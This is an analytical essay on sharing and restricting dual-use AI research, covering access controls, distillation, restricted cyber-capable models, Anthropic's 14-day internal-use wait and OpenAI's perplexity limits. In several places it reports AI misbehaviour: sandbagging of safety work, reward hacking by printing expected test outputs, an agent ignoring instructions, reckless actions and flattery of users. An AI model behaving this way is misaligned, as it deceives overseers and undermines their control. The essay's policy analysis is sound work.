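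California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Britain allows them within limits, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that some DeepMind staff there had to wait up to a year before joining a competitor. A year-long wait would outlast the four months in the example, but it would also keep a safety researcher from taking useful knowledge to a company that needs it.

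If someone takes the method to a rival after two months, the delay in the example falls from six days to three. A single departure therefore matters little when the gain is small and quickly rediscovered. It matters far more for the methods where secrecy would otherwise be most valuable, which are also the ones a competitor would pay most to acquire by hiring someone.

### Sharing with some people, or later

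Researchers can also share a method with a limited group. Soares wanted the option of sharing a finding only with other closed safety groups or with those that took security seriously, and Conjecture's private level allowed this. Suppose the inventors in the example give the method to 100 vetted safety researchers, each with a 99% chance of keeping it secret. The chance that none of them leaks it is only 37%. But a leak halfway through loses only three days of delay, and by then the 100 researchers will have been using the method. For methods that bring small gains, vetted sharing keeps much of the safety benefit with little downside. It's riskier for a method that would take others years to find, and it excludes newcomers whom nobody has vetted.

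Delayed publication avoids that problem. Before publishing its work on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, MIRI spent time checking that the result wasn't dangerous. DeepMind has used a longer delay for commercial reasons. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that it had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategically important. For the method in the example, a six-month embargo would hold rivals back exactly as long as permanent secrecy, because they would find the method after four months either way. The embargo would also guarantee that outside safety researchers eventually get it. Permanent secrecy holds rivals back longer only when rediscovery takes longer than the embargo.

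A third option is to publish the findings but withhold the code. Anthropic described its circuit-tracing method in March 2025, including results on its own Claude 3.5 Haiku, and released the software about two months later. Outsiders could learn the method and try it on open models, but they couldn't check the results on Haiku because its weights remain private.

Withholding code gives less protection than it used to, because AI agents can write much of it from a description. The most valuable thing a competitor learns from a paper may be that the idea works, since the competitor then knows where to direct its own effort. Conjecture took this seriously enough to forbid staff from revealing even the company's interest in a known technique for faster training.

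## Restricting who may use a model

A company that doesn't publish its training methods may still sell access to the resulting model. Competitors can then use it to write code, compare the model with their own, or save its answers as training data. Outside alignment researchers need much the same access, since they can't study how a model misbehaves without running it. To help those researchers without helping competitors, a developer has to control who uses the model and for what.

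### Forms of access control

The strictest control is not to release the model. Nobody outside the company can then use it, for safety or anything else, unless someone steals its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The company may detect a theft by noticing an unusually large transfer of data. Its own staff can still use the model.

A developer can also release a model only to organisations it has chosen. This keeps out anonymous attackers, but also most researchers. Since the developer knows every customer and can usually read what they send, it has a fair chance of noticing if a security firm starts asking how to train a language model.

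Under tiered access, everyone can use the model, but only users the developer has vetted can use its most dangerous functions. Refusals and filters restrict everyone else, though they do not stop every attempt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI therefore adds separate detectors, and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. A verified user who lends out an account is harder to catch, because the requests look legitimate until their content changes.

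Contract terms are the easiest control to impose. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) quotes Anthropic's terms, which forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service", including by training competing models without Anthropic's approval. Such terms stop companies that want to keep their access or avoid a lawsuit. Anthropic can inspect the requests, but whether a request breaks the contract often depends on what the customer later does with the answer on its own computers.

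### Anthropic's dispute with OpenAI

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for misaligned behaviour. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Each company used the other's API, the service through which software sends requests to a model. Each also relaxed some of the filters around its own models that would have interrupted the tests, so an ordinary customer couldn't have run every test.

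Anthropic tested four OpenAI models by having a Claude agent play users and invent situations, and had Claude score the conversations. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's best models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with harmful requests, including by giving detailed advice on attacking sporting events. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree.

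OpenAI (2025) ran its own tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both models were good at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were easier than o3 to trick into breaking safety rules. In tests of how often models make things up, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and got more wrong.

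These results could help either company make safer models, but even a test that both regard as safety work reveals something about a rival's product. A competitor that learns how often Claude declines to answer knows where customers may find it frustrating. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly confirmed its own existing research priorities, so it probably learned little it could use to compete with Claude.

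On 1 August, after the tests but before either company published its results, Anthropic announced that it had withdrawn OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude. Its spokesperson told WIRED that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ahead of the launch of GPT-5, and that this violated the terms. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports, citing WIRED, that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools. OpenAI replied that comparing AI systems is standard in the industry and helps improve safety. It was also disappointed because its own API remained open to Anthropic.

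Anthropic said OpenAI could still have access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. If OpenAI's description of its use of Claude was complete, this exception would have restored all the access it lost. Anthropic's account implies that OpenAI had also used Claude as a tool while preparing GPT-5. Neither company published logs, so outsiders can't tell how much of the use was measurement and how much was engineering.

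The exception also leaves a gap. Suppose an engineer gives Claude and an unfinished GPT-5 the same 500 programming problems, finds the 60 that only Claude solves, and trains GPT-5 on similar ones. The requests to Claude are benchmarking and the later training is capability work, but Anthropic sees only the requests. Anthropic could close this gap by having a neutral body run the tests and pass on only the safety scores. OpenAI thought that independent evaluators, such as the British and American government institutes, could be particularly useful in this area.

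Losing access to Anthropic's models can't have slowed OpenAI much, because GPT-5 came out about a week later. Anthropic had also cut off Windsurf, a coding tool, earlier that year after rumours that OpenAI might buy it. Both decisions look more like attempts to protect Anthropic's product from a rival than to slow capability work in general. Even so, Anthropic continued to allow OpenAI access for safety tests when it could have closed the account.

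### Restricted releases in 2026

The largest restricted releases of 2026 had a different aim. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company withheld the model from general release largely because both attackers and defenders could use this skill. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require the company to withhold it.

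Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limited them to using the model for cybersecurity. *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and mentions over 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. Google, one of Anthropic's two main rivals, and Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, are also partners. Anthropic relied on the terms of use to keep both companies from using the model in capability work, so the restriction was more effective at excluding criminals than competitors.

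Anthropic itself went on using the model. Its staff got an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour alignment review and six weeks before the partners got access. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the model as "widely deployed within Anthropic", including for research and for training other models, sometimes with little human involvement. The update covers what the model might do inside the company, such as quietly doing poor work on safety research. It leaves out dangers from outside use because so few outsiders had the model.

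In a survey of 18 Anthropic employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic concluded that the model wasn't close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones, and that AI assistance didn't explain the model's unusually large gains over earlier models.

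The public got a model of this class on 9 June, when Anthropic released the same new model in two forms. According to Anthropic, Fable 5, which is open to everyone, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5, which is open to a few trusted partners, has some of those safeguards removed. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using a model of this class for 15 weeks. If it made their research 10% faster than the previous model had, they would have gained about ten days. The 10% figure is only an assumption, but it shows that a restriction meant to stop hackers can also give the developer a small head start.

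OpenAI also prepared a limited release rather than undercutting Anthropic with an open one. Two days after the Mythos announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a cybersecurity product for a small group of partners. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it restricted the advanced cyber functions rather than the whole model. The model went first to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying ChatGPT customers and developers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got the cyber functions at first, and a programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, was to follow.

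Like Anthropic, OpenAI said it restricted access to help defenders before attackers had equal tools. It also had a commercial interest. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, and a company that keeps its best cyber functions for vetted customers can presumably charge more for them. This doesn't make the danger less real, but the restriction cost OpenAI less than a full delay would have.

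OpenAI's staff also used Astra, including as coding agents, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company first required an alignment evaluation and a period of restricted use. The card doesn't give the date when staff got access, but the software developer Willison (2026) noticed that the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of AI agents rose from about $150 to $600 after late July, and guessed that staff got Astra then. Better tools or higher limits could also explain the rise.

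When OpenAI tightened its internal rules for Astra in August, much of the computing moved to other models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calculates that those models took up about 85% of the chips that Astra lost in the first week, in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed. The access rule for one model therefore did little to reduce the total amount of research.

### The Claude that Anthropic held back in 2022

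thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, calls Mythos Preview the first model other than OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019, that a developer initially kept from the public altogether. That leaves out an early version of Claude. Anthropic trained it in the spring of 2022 and, as the company explained a year later, decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Anthropic released Claude the following March, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4.

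By not releasing Claude in June 2022, Anthropic may have delayed the public's access to a capable chatbot, and with it the AI boom, by about half a year at most. Once ChatGPT was out, the public already had such a chatbot, so holding Claude back until March 2023 no longer delayed access to one, and OpenAI gained users and name recognition in the meantime.

Anthropic's restraint probably delayed AI as a whole by much less than half a year. Christiano and his critic estimated that ChatGPT sped AI up by anywhere from one to sixteen weeks. An earlier Claude might have had less effect, because few people had heard of Anthropic and it might not have built a free website for the general public. On these guesses, the delay was somewhere between a few days and a few months.

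The delay also let Anthropic study a capable assistant without having to support customers, and it published Constitutional AI that December. But it gave up a chance to be first in a market that OpenAI then dominated for years, and a company with less revenue has less to spend on safety research. The restraint may not even have reduced the competitive pressure on OpenAI. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives had hurried ChatGPT out partly because they feared another company would release a chatbot first.

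Holding back Mythos Preview cost Anthropic less than withholding a chatbot for half a year in 2022, because the company could keep selling its other models and had paying partners for this one. The delay also had a lasting benefit, because flaws that partners repair before attackers get a similar model stay repaired. The 2022 delay had no comparable benefit, apart from whatever Anthropic's researchers learned.

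### Copying a model from its outputs

Once a developer sells access to a model, a competitor can collect its answers and train another model to imitate them, a practice called distillation. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples for less than $500, then trained a small Meta model on them to produce a passable assistant called Alpaca. Researchers at Berkeley soon found that models trained this way picked up ChatGPT's style but little of its knowledge.

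Copying works better when the answers include the model's reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a smaller, 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead.

Leading American companies therefore hide much of their models' reasoning from customers. This makes the models harder to copy, but it also hides evidence of what a model was planning. Bowman and colleagues had to leave out tests that depend on private reasoning text, even though OpenAI was cooperating with them.

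Contracts forbid this kind of copying, but it is difficult to detect. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By Anthropic's figures, that is roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a month. Sixteen million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $2 million at the price Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview, $125 per million output tokens. That is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

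A developer can't distinguish copying from a safety test by volume alone. Anthropic's scores in the joint exercise came from about 1,000 conversations with 16 replies each and 250 with 40 replies each. If those numbers apply to each model, its agent collected some 104,000 replies from OpenAI's four models. Anthropic attributed a comparable number, about 150,000 exchanges, to DeepSeek. A developer also has to look at the content of the requests, and even that can be ambiguous, because a thousand difficult questions about honesty could serve as a test or as training material.

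Releasing a model only to selected partners largely prevents copying on this scale, because the developer vets each customer organisation and nobody can open thousands of false accounts. This protection ends when the model is released to the public.

### Open-weight models

A competitor may be able to reproduce a restricted model without access to it. When OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, two graduate students at Brown University used its published description to train a model of the same size. They released their model that August, three months before OpenAI released the original.

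Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private, and nobody can withdraw access afterwards. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. The lag may be longer, since most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and Epoch puts Chinese developers seven months behind on average. Both figures measure general ability, and the lag in the ability to carry out cyberattacks could be different.

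If those averages hold, keeping a model from the public gives defenders three to seven months before people can download a similar model, which is enough time to fix many known flaws. Restricting access does little to slow capability work, because the developers best able to advance capabilities have their own models and least need a competitor's.

### What outside alignment researchers lose

Alignment researchers in universities and small nonprofits can't train a frontier model themselves, so a restriction that barely affects Google can end their work on the restricted model. Most of the original partners for Mythos Preview were technology and security companies. Anthropic also gave the model to some outside testers, including government organisations, but a researcher without an invitation had to wait for Fable 5 in June.

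Outside researchers would have had good reason to study Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model its best aligned by essentially all available measures, but the company also reported rare cases in which the model acted recklessly, and warned that its own methods could easily prove inadequate for much more advanced systems. Outsiders could not check most of this themselves. They could study an open-weight model instead, as they often must for interpretability research, but a weaker model may not misbehave in the same way.

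General release solves only part of the problem. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may pause legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity and long agent runs. Alignment experiments often need such runs, or scenarios that give a model an incentive to break into something. Anthropic and OpenAI could ask each other to relax their filters, but a doctoral student would have less influence over either company.

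Researchers who do get special access depend on the company they examine. OpenAI said it would have "select AI safety organizations" test Astra, and an organisation that also hopes to test the next model has a reason to soften its criticism. Invited tests can also come too late. By the time Anthropic and OpenAI published their joint results, OpenAI had already launched GPT-5, which Anthropic hadn't been able to test.

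Developers could create a tier for alignment researchers like the one OpenAI has for cyber defenders, with identity checks, relaxed filters and a monthly quota. A quota of 30,000 answers would be enough to repeat Anthropic's audit on one model. Careful vetting could probably stop a competitor from getting the more than 500 accounts it would need to collect 16 million answers in a month, but it would need only five accounts to collect 150,000 in that time.

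## Anthropic's 14-day wait before new models may do capability research

Access controls stop outsiders from using a model, but the developer's own staff usually keep using it, as Anthropic's did with Claude Mythos Preview. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a rule limiting such use at Anthropic. For two weeks after the company finishes training a new frontier model, its staff may use the model for safety research but not for capability research.

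The rule is directly relevant to diversion because a company can use a method or model for capability work without sharing it. The rule is harder to apply than a ban on publishing because someone has to decide what each piece of work is for.

### What the rule covers

For the first 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the rule in full. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

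Many models are exempt from the wait. A cheaper model that can do only what older ones already could doesn't advance the frontier, so Anthropic may use it for capability work immediately. The older models also remain available for any purpose. The 14 days begin when training ends, and Anthropic decides when that is. Its staff first used an early version of Mythos Preview, so how the rule treats unfinished versions could matter as much as the number of days.

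Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait on every company at or near the frontier. It would last 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. He describes the use of AI in AI research as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters data. At the other end is full recursive self-improvement without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should do it.

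A waiting period lets companies keep using AI in research, but gives people time to study each model before it helps build the next. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

The wait is one of five principles he proposes for legislation. Under the others, as Parekh (2026) summarises them in *AI*, companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, submit to testing, and admit outside evaluators. They could pass certain capability thresholds only if safety and security improved to match. Regulators could block internal training as well as public releases.

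### The delayed training run

In the same essay, Amodei explained why Anthropic has delayed the start of its next training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to better protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment.

Mathur lists some of the work. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write. It is also improving its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments. Before adopting a significant new algorithm, it now assesses whether the algorithm is safe and whether people can still monitor a model trained with it.

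The last measure could delay a capability method until safety researchers have examined it. The work on data and training environments is more ambiguous, because better environments may also produce a more capable model. If so, Anthropic will make up part of the six weeks through work it describes as alignment.

In its stock-market prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month to protect model weights. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It accepts that some part of the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

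Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Without a limit on internal use, such a pause would give the company's researchers a longer period of exclusive access to the best model. The 14-day rule covers only the start of that period.

### Four projects during the wait

Suppose Anthropic has just finished a new frontier model and four teams ask to use it on the third day. The projects below are invented.

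| Project | Status under the rule |
|---|---|
| Search the new model's conversations for signs that it deceives users | Exempt |
| Find a mix of training text that makes the next model better at mathematics | Barred |
| Repair programming tasks that models can pass by cheating, which also raises coding scores | Disputed |
| Speed up training software so that the alignment team can run more experiments | Disputed |

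The third project deals with reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. For example, a model might write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. If the new model finds and repairs 5,000 tasks that allow this, the next model will cheat less. It will also have to learn to write programs that work, which might raise its score on an ordinary coding test from 70% to 76%. The project is therefore both safety work and capability work.

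Anthropic's rule depends on what the research is "aimed at". If the team set out to stop cheating, the project is exempt and the six points are a side effect. For the law, Amodei proposes that a new model can't be "used to enhance" the capabilities of future frontier models, which could cover the same project because of its effect. The difference may be accidental, since he was outlining a principle rather than drafting a statute, but Congress would have to choose between aim and effect. Judging projects by their aim would let companies relabel capability work, while judging them by their effect could block a lot of useful safety work, because models that behave better are often more useful.

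Anthropic could avoid some of these disputes by also restricting who may use the new model's results. For example, it could let the alignment team use the faster software immediately but keep it from capability teams until the wait is over. As Amodei states the rule, however, it limits what the new model works on and doesn't seem to limit who may use what the model produces. If it doesn't, the alignment team could repair the programming tasks on the third day and hand them to the coding team on the fourth.

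The rule works better for automated alignment researchers, which a developer can switch to capability work by changing the score they are told to improve. During the wait, agents running on the new model are allowed to try to reduce deception but not to raise a mathematics score, and an inspector could tell which they are doing by reading their instructions. Agents running on last year's model are allowed to do either.

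### Who decides and who could check

Anthropic currently decides for itself which work counts as safety and which as capability. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge this, but Tech Trenches points out that he doesn't say whether anyone will check that Anthropic waits the 14 days, or record which jobs used the new model. The newsletter's author has seen a coding agent twice ignore an instruction written in capital letters, and concludes that a written rule is only a request unless software enforces it.

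Anthropic could enforce the 14-day wait with software. During that time, the new model would respond only to accounts belonging to approved safety projects, and each project would record its purpose before starting. Approved teams could still label capability work as safety work, so someone would have to check what they did.

Embedded evaluators could do this. They are outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Amodei bases the idea on bank supervision. Anthropic committed to using them in September, and OpenAI promised to do the same. In October, Anthropic agreed to have METR assess its models and safety practices.

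Suppose the new model carries out 10,000 jobs during the wait, and 1% of them are capability work that somebody has labelled as safety. If an evaluator picks 300 jobs at random, the chance that at least one is mislabelled is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%.

The evaluator would still have to recognise the mislabelled job, which could require access to the code and data that the company guards most closely. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. METR saw a good deal inside Anthropic, but the company then redacted much of METR's evidence. A report on the waiting period would have to disclose fewer secrets, since it could give the number of exempt jobs, the number in dispute, and the share of the sample that the evaluator thought Anthropic had labelled wrongly.

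### How much time the wait costs

Anthropic continues capability research with the older model during the wait, so it loses less than 14 days of progress. If researchers work 1.8 times as fast with the old model as without AI, and 2.0 times as fast with the new one, the wait sets them back by 1.4 days. These speeds are assumptions, though METR found that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it used to.

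In 14 days with the old model, the researchers do work that would take them 14 × 1.8 = 25.2 days without AI. With the new model they would have done 28 days' worth. They then need 1.4 days at the new speed to make up the missing 2.8. In general,

delay = wait × (1 − old speed / new speed).

| Old speed | New speed | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 days | 6 days | 9 days |
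| 1.2 | 2.0 | 5.6 days | 24 days | 36 days |
| 2 | 4 | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 2 | 10 | 11.2 days | 48 days | 72 days |

If a new generation takes four months, a 1.4-day delay makes it about 1% longer and a nine-day delay about 7% longer. The wait matters more when the new model is much better at research than the old one, which is also when people have the most reason to examine it first.

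The length of the wait also limits how quickly models can build one another. If each model has to wait before it helps with the next, a 14-day wait allows up to 26 rounds of improvement a year, and a 90-day wait allows about four. If AI systems could otherwise finish a new generation every few weeks, only the longer wait would slow them much.

The exemption also gives safety teams the better model first. In the top row of the table, this helps little because they work only about 11% faster for two weeks than they would with the old model. In the bottom row, safety researchers could do 140 days' worth of unassisted work during a 14-day wait, compared with 28 days' worth for capability researchers. Safety teams would need enough staff and chips to take advantage of this, and some experiments take longer than two weeks however good the model is.

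### Criticism of the wait and Amodei's answers

Häggström finds the 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will bring AI to the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Even if nobody makes any progress during the waits, they would delay that point by only 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After seeing the new numbers, he thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison, and he wants the driver to stop.

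He makes clear that his 84 days are an upper limit. At 1.4 days per generation, six generations would gain just over eight days. But the same upper limit for a 90-day wait is 540 days, or about a year and a half, so his arithmetic is a much stronger argument against Anthropic's experiment than against the proposed law. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors must too. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever others do.

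Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the world would lose large benefits, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. These are reasons not to halt, but they don't explain why Anthropic chose 14 days instead of 60 or 90. At the speeds in the table's first row, a voluntary 90-day wait would set the company back nine days, far less than the six weeks by which it has already postponed its training run. The setback would reach six weeks only if the new model made research nearly twice as fast as the old one did. Anthropic may expect gains that large, or it may want to learn how to classify projects before it commits to more.

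Mowshowitz is more worried about enforcement. He likes the idea of required risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. He thinks Anthropic could game one too, and notes that Anthropic wrote a document to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, separate from its own policy. Companies already test their models before release, so he asks what would happen to a company whose results were bad. A waiting period would also be easy to game if companies could satisfy it just by stating on a form that their work was for safety.

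He also sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely, or of how Anthropic would notice if it couldn't. He would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer took part.

Amodei and Tech Trenches partly agree on enforcement. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that one company retreating from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. He therefore wants binding rules and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. Tech Trenches replies that Amodei's warning about self-regulation applies exactly to the 14-day wait.

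#### Whether the law would protect Anthropic from competitors

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and then "close the club" behind them. According to Freedom Bunker, he also thinks Amodei has not considered how to control the officials who would have power over AI. Tech Trenches similarly argues that Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in its stock-market listing, can afford government tests, an embedded evaluator and a long wait, while a laboratory still trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with far less money.

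Amodei answered the general accusation in August, before he proposed the wait. He told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, for example by exempting companies below a certain revenue. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply such rules only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations whose developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. These limits would exempt most start-ups but not a well-funded challenger.

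The effect of the wait depends on how the law defines a model "with significantly greater capabilities". If the comparison is with the best model anyone has built, the leader has to wait and a challenger that is catching up doesn't, so the challenger would gain from the rule. If the comparison is with the company's own previous model, both have to wait, and the challenger could lose more time because its models may improve by larger steps.

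Chinese developers wouldn't have to wait under either definition. Amodei thinks the United States can be somewhat cautious because its companies are usually six to 12 months ahead. He wants to protect that lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off China's remote access to data centres and acting against distillation. At the speeds in the table's first row, a 90-day wait would delay an American company by 27 days over three generations. At those in the last row, the delay would be about seven months, which is longer than a six-month lead. The wait would therefore set American companies back the most in the situation for which Amodei designed it.

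Anthropic's lobbying gives critics another reason for doubt. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that the company had pitched to Congress, which Politico reported in October. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state rules, but within two days of the full text surfacing, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise that part. In the November essay, Amodei wants federal law "primarily" to set a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He names no bill or sponsor for the speed limit.

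### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a different proposal eight days before Amodei's. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggests that developers agree on limits for the models themselves, based partly on how well a model predicts text. Developers would not cross the first limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

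Pachocki uses the logarithm of perplexity. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities were about 2.7 and 2.5. OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, a perplexity of about 2.0, but doesn't know what they will be.

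Such a limit would apply whether a developer called a project safety or capability work. If repairing faulty training data brought a model's score down to the limit, the developer would have to stop there. Developers would also have a commercial reason to fund monitoring research, since they would need its results to go further. Pachocki expects AI to help with that research, but probably not fast enough to match the possible acceleration in pretraining.

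Perplexity, however, misses major gains in capability. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models drastically more capable without lowering their perplexity. In OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity from GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. It would also miss most of the alignment tools that developers can turn to capability work, because RLHF, rewards based on interpretability and automated post-training all operate after pretraining. Pachocki does say that the limits should use other measurements too.

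Comparing companies would also be difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, with a total loss of 1,200. If one divides the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71, and only the second looks close to the limit. Measuring the loss per character would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had used in training.

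Altman backed Pachocki's proposal. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. A company under commercial pressure would have an incentive to declare the milestone reached, much as it would to call a project safety work under Amodei's rule.

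On 30 November, the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman called for limits on how intelligent superintelligence can become relative to people. In Tech Trenches' account of the essay, OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asks every frontier developer to make the same commitment. A limit on intelligence would presumably apply to all work, including safety research. But the essay sets no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body, so a developer can't use it to decide whether a particular project may go ahead.

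Press reports up to 2 December mention no response by Google, Meta or xAI to the waiting period. Their leaders had reacted to Amodei's September essay, in which he called for a slower pace but did not propose a wait. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported him within hours, according to Parekh, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told companies to police themselves without seeking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. All three companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes as emphasising self-regulation. Google has released four frontier models since mid-October, and one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

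## The arguments over doing and sharing dual-purpose alignment work

Anthropic's 14-day wait limits what its staff may do with a new model, but no similar rule covers a researcher's new ideas. A researcher whose idea would probably help both alignment and capability work has to decide for herself whether to pursue it and whom to tell. Some people in AI safety think she should often not pursue it, because faster AI development leaves less time for alignment research. Others think companies will adopt only the alignment methods that also improve their products. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks nobody can call a technical advance safe without knowing who will use it.

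### Research time that extra people can't replace

*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* proposes judging a project by how much it speeds up AI for each gain in alignment, rather than by whether it is dual-use. Nate Soares of MIRI occasionally hears researchers defend their work this way, saying it helps alignment more than capability. He thinks the defence wrongly treats all alignment research as interchangeable, and that most such projects still do more harm than good.

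Soares distinguishes parallel research, which many people can divide up and do at the same time, from serial research, in which each step depends on the one before. In his invented example, aligning a human-level AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces that can't be sped up by adding people. Even if all four are done at the same time, the whole project takes at least 25 years.

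If human-level AI is 26 years away and the research that can't be done in parallel needs 25 years, the researchers have a year to spare. If a project then completes all 900 person-years of parallel research, which is 90% of the total work, but brings human-level AI forward by two years, the researchers are left a year short for the rest.

Soares considers observing how current models behave mostly parallel work, since many people can do it at once, but he considers developing the right concepts for thinking about minds mostly serial. He compares the latter to general relativity, which he doubts anyone could have found without years of concentrated thought. Sometimes a new generation has to grow up with a flawed theory before someone sees past it. If a field needs three such rounds, no amount of money will let it finish them in five years.

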